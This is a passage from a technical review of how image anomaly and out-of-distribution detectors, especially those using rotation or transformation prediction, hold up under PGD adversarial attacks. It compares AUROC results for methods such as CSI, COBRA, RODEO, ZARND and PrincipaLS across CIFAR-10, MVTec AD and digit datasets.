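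The attacker also doesn't need to succeed on every copy, because the score is an average over the copies. If the network gives the correct angle a probability of 90% on normal images and 40% on an anomaly, the losses are about 0.11 and 0.92. An attack that raises the anomaly's probability to an average of about 95% lowers its loss to 0.05, so the detector ranks it as more normal than the normal images. In Golan and El-Yaniv's digit test, raising the score visibly turned a 0 into something like a 3, but the attacker's budget keeps the change too small to notice.

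Bergman and Hoshen attacked networks that each predict eight transformations, picked at random from the 72. When they used PGD to alter CIFAR-10 anomalies, the attacked network's accuracy at recognising the anomalies' transformations rose by 12.8%. The same altered images raised accuracy by only 3% on a network trained with a different set of eight transformations. They therefore recommend choosing transformations at random.

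This helps only if the attacker doesn't know the neural network, since an attacker with full knowledge would attack the right one directly. On records of network connections, the increase was 3.7% for the attacked network, 1.3% for one with the same transformations but different starting weights, and 0.2% for one with other transformations. Most of the protection on these records therefore came from hiding the weights.

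### How far AUROC falls

Bergman and Hoshen measured accuracy at recognising transformations, and we can't work out from that how many anomalies get past the detector. Later comparisons measured AUROC under attack, but none includes a detector that uses only transformation predictions. The closest is CSI, which adds a rotation layer's output to a contrastive score.

Mirzaei and colleagues attacked CSI's anomaly score with 1,000 steps of PGD from ten random starting points. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) used the same attack with a larger budget for small images. The table shows CSI's AUROC with one normal class.

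| Collection | Clean | Attacked, smaller budget | Attacked, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 10.6% (4/255) | 2.7% (8/255) |
| CIFAR-100 superclasses | 89.6% | 11.9% (4/255) | 2.5% (8/255) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% | 5.8% (4/255) | 4.1% (8/255) |

These values are far below the 50% expected from random guessing because the attack makes anomalies look normal and normal images look anomalous. At 2.7%, the detector gives the normal image the higher anomaly score in almost every pair of one normal and one anomalous image. The attack targets CSI's combined score, so the results don't show whether the rotation layer is easier or harder to fool than the contrastive part.

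Detectors that don't predict transformations are just as fragile. In the tests that limited the attacker to smaller changes, PatchCore fell from 99.1% to 7.2% on the factory photographs of MVTec AD, where the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 2 levels. Transformaly, which uses pretrained features, fell from 98.3% to 3.7% on CIFAR-10.

Detectors that reconstruct images have the same problem. Lo, Oza and Patel (2021), in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, attacked an autoencoder by raising its reconstruction error on normal images and lowering it on anomalies. Its AUROC fell from 96.4% to 5.1% on handwritten digits (budget 25/255) and from 55.0% to 3.4% on CIFAR-10 (budget 8/255). Some earlier tests altered only the anomalies or only the normal images, which makes a detector look more robust than it is.

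### Why ordinary adversarial training isn't enough

Like a classifier, a detector can learn from attacked images, but a one-class detector has only normal images to learn from. It therefore learns to keep scores low for attacked normal images without learning to keep them high for attacked anomalies. In tests by Lo and colleagues, adversarial training raised the autoencoder's AUROC under attack to 35.7% on digits and 14.5% on CIFAR-10, both still below the 50% expected from guessing.

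They also added Hendrycks and colleagues' rotation head to this training. With the autoencoder, AUROC under attack was 33.3% on digits and 13.9% on CIFAR-10, slightly lower than without the head. When they repeated the test with six other reconstruction-based detectors, the head helped two of them on digits, but on CIFAR-10 all seven detectors did worse with it. These detectors score an image by how well they reconstruct it, so the head could help only by improving the shared features, which it evidently didn't do.

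Lo and colleagues' method, PrincipaLS, compresses the autoencoder's features to a few directions learned from the normal class, which limits how much an attack can alter them. It reached 70.6% on attacked digits but only 24.6% on attacked CIFAR-10 images.

### Training on attacked stand-in anomalies

The obvious next step is to add stand-in anomalies and attack them during training too. How well this works depends on how close the stand-ins are to the normal images. *RODEO* supports this with a simplified calculation in which normal points lie around zero, real anomalies around a point $a$ and stand-ins around a point $a'$, all in bell-shaped clouds with a spread of 1. The classifier learns a boundary halfway between the normal points and the stand-ins. Under an attack of size $\epsilon$, its false-alarm rate and its rate of missed anomalies add up to

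$$\Big[1-\Phi\big(\tfrac{\|a'\|}{2}-\epsilon\big)\Big] + \Big[1-\Phi\big(\|a\|\cos\theta-\tfrac{\|a'\|}{2}-\epsilon\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $a$ and $a'$, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve value is below $z$.

Suppose the anomalies are at a distance of 4, the stand-ins lie in the same direction and $\epsilon$ is 0.5. If the stand-ins are also at 4, both error rates are about 7%. If the stand-ins are at 6, the boundary moves outwards and the classifier misses 31% of the anomalies. But moving the boundary doesn't change the order of the scores, so this calculation can't explain a fall in AUROC.

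The experiments are better evidence. Mirzaei and colleagues trained the same kind of detector with different stand-ins and attacked each version with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Stand-in anomalies | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Digits, clean | Digits, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 64.4% | 15.2% | 60.1% | 11.6% |
| ImageNet photographs | 87.3% | 69.3% | 90.0% | 42.8% |
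| Generated by RODEO | 87.4% | 70.2% | 99.4% | 94.6% |

RODEO generates its stand-ins from the normal images and the name of their class. For screws, it collects related words, such as "nail", and descriptions of defects, such as "broken screw". It then adds noise to a photograph of a screw and removes the noise with an image generator, while CLIP guides the result towards one of these descriptions. A filter discards images that still match the word "screw" too closely. A classifier then learns to separate normal images from stand-ins, with both under PGD attack, and its output for the stand-in class is the anomaly score.

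On CIFAR-10, RODEO gained less than a point over using ordinary ImageNet photographs. Its advantage was large on digits, which look nothing like photographs. It did poorly on MVTec AD, scoring 61.5% on clean images and 14.9% on attacked ones.

### Making stand-ins with transformations

COBRA, the method from the work on spurious negative pairs, makes stand-ins for anomalies without outside images and uses transformation prediction to check them. It first trains a network to recognise which of several strong transformations, such as rotation, blur or rearranged patches, has been applied to a normal image. It then fits a probability distribution to the network's features for the normal images. To make a stand-in, it applies at least two transformations to a normal image in random order, and repeats this until the result's features are less probable than those of about 95% of the normal images.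 This check is needed because some transformed images still look normal, such as a rotated image of a bottle seen from above.

The detector itself is then trained under attack with contrastive learning, which usually pushes even two normal images apart. Mirzaei and colleagues call such pairs "spurious negative pairs" because separating them doesn't help separate normal images from anomalies. COBRA adds a term that pushes each image away from its own transformed version, and trains a classifier to tell original images from transformed ones. At test time, an image's anomaly score depends on its similarity to the closest training image.

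Under attack, rotation alone reached an AUROC of 60.7% on CIFAR-10, almost as high as the 62.3% reached with the full set of transformations. On MVTec AD, rotation alone reached only 12.9%, compared with 75.1% for the full set. The choice of transformation therefore matters under attack for much the same reasons as on clean images.

Some of COBRA's results are hard to believe because detection improved under attack. On handwritten digits, its AUROC rose from 92.8% on clean images to 96.4% on attacked ones, and on photographs of carpet from 60.7% to 84.9%. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a working attack should never improve detection. The search for harmful changes must have failed in these cases, which makes the other figures for attacked images less certain too.

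### Starting from robust features

A detector can also avoid training on anomalies. In *Killing it with Zero-Shot*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) use a network already trained adversarially on ImageNet, without changing it. Their method, ZARND, scores images by nearest-neighbour distance, as Reiss and colleagues did with an ordinary network. The robust network's features change less when an attacker alters the pixels, so the distances do too.

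Under 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255, AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.9% to 0.0% with ordinary ImageNet features and from 89.7% to 62.4% with the robust features used in ZARND. When the COBRA team attacked ZARND with 1,000 steps and ten starting points, AUROC dropped to 56.0%. On the CIFAR-100 superclasses, the stronger attack lowered it from 62.9% to 47.6%, slightly worse than guessing.

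The next table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 under 1,000-step PGD. A dash means the main comparisons include no figure for that budget.

| Detector | Clean | Attacked, 4/255 | Attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 94.3% | 10.6% | 2.7% |
| PrincipaLS | about 58% | 33.2% | 23.6% |
| ZARND | 89.7% | 56.0% | – |
| COBRA | 83.7% | 62.3% | – |
| RODEO | 87.4% | – | 70.2% |

RODEO scored higher than COBRA under an attack twice as large, but unlike COBRA, it relies on models trained on many millions of outside images.

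All three newer methods lose some accuracy on clean images. Replacing COBRA's adversarial training with ordinary training raised its mean clean AUROC by 6.6 points, from 84.1% to 90.7%. Using robust features lowered ZARND's clean AUROC by 4.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 20.1 points on chest images of Covid-19 patients, but raised it by 3 points on digits. RODEO scored 6.9 points below CSI on clean CIFAR-10 images, and Mirzaei and colleagues acknowledge that its clean performance lags behind the best detectors. A user who expects unfamiliar images but no attackers would do better with an ordinary detector.

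### Detection and robustness in one model

Hendrycks and colleagues claimed that rotation prediction improves both detection and resistance to attack, but they showed each benefit in a different network. The network they used as a detector had a rotation head and ordinary training. They tested the adversarially trained network on classifying attacked images from known classes, and didn't report how well it detected unfamiliar images.

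Shao, Perera and colleagues (2020), in *Open-set Adversarial Defense*, tried to make a single network both resist attacks and detect unknown classes. The network learns to classify attacked images, to reconstruct clean images from them and to predict the rotation of attacked rotated copies. A final step, OpenMax, adds an "unknown" class for images whose features lie far from the average of every known class. They treated six CIFAR-10 classes as known and four as unknown, attacked all the images, and measured accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting the unknown ones.

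Adding rotation prediction to the network with a decoder raised accuracy from 68.8% to 71.9% and AUROC from 67.3% to 68.5%. A follow-up, *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (2022), repeats the comparison with three versions of the network. Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 3.3 points in all three, while AUROC changed by −0.3 to +1.2 points. For the version with only a decoder and a rotation head, the follow-up reports an AUROC of 67.0%, compared with 68.5% from Shao and colleagues. This 1.5-point difference, on what appears to be the same network, is larger than any of the AUROC gains from adding rotation prediction.

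The attack was also the wrong one for testing a detector. It used five steps of PGD to raise the classification loss. Unknown images have no correct label, so for these the attack pushed the network away from whatever class it had predicted. This may make the network less confident and the image look more unfamiliar, whereas an attacker wants the image to look normal.

In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) criticised this kind of test and attacked the detection scores directly. On CIFAR-10, perturbations of up to 8/255 drastically changed the scores of Shao and colleagues' method for both familiar and unfamiliar images. Almost all the earlier defences they tested did worse than random guessing.

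Rotation prediction has improved detection on clean images and classification under attack, but these studies don't show that it improves detection under a direct attack. Lo and colleagues came closest to testing this and found no consistent benefit. Better detection and better robustness may also be hard to combine, because adversarial training on known classes teaches the rotation head to keep predicting correctly when someone alters a familiar image. Detecting an attacked anomaly depends on the head still getting the rotation wrong, which that training doesn't teach. A proper test would take the adversarially trained network of Hendrycks and colleagues, score images with both heads, and run PGD on the combined score for familiar and unfamiliar images.
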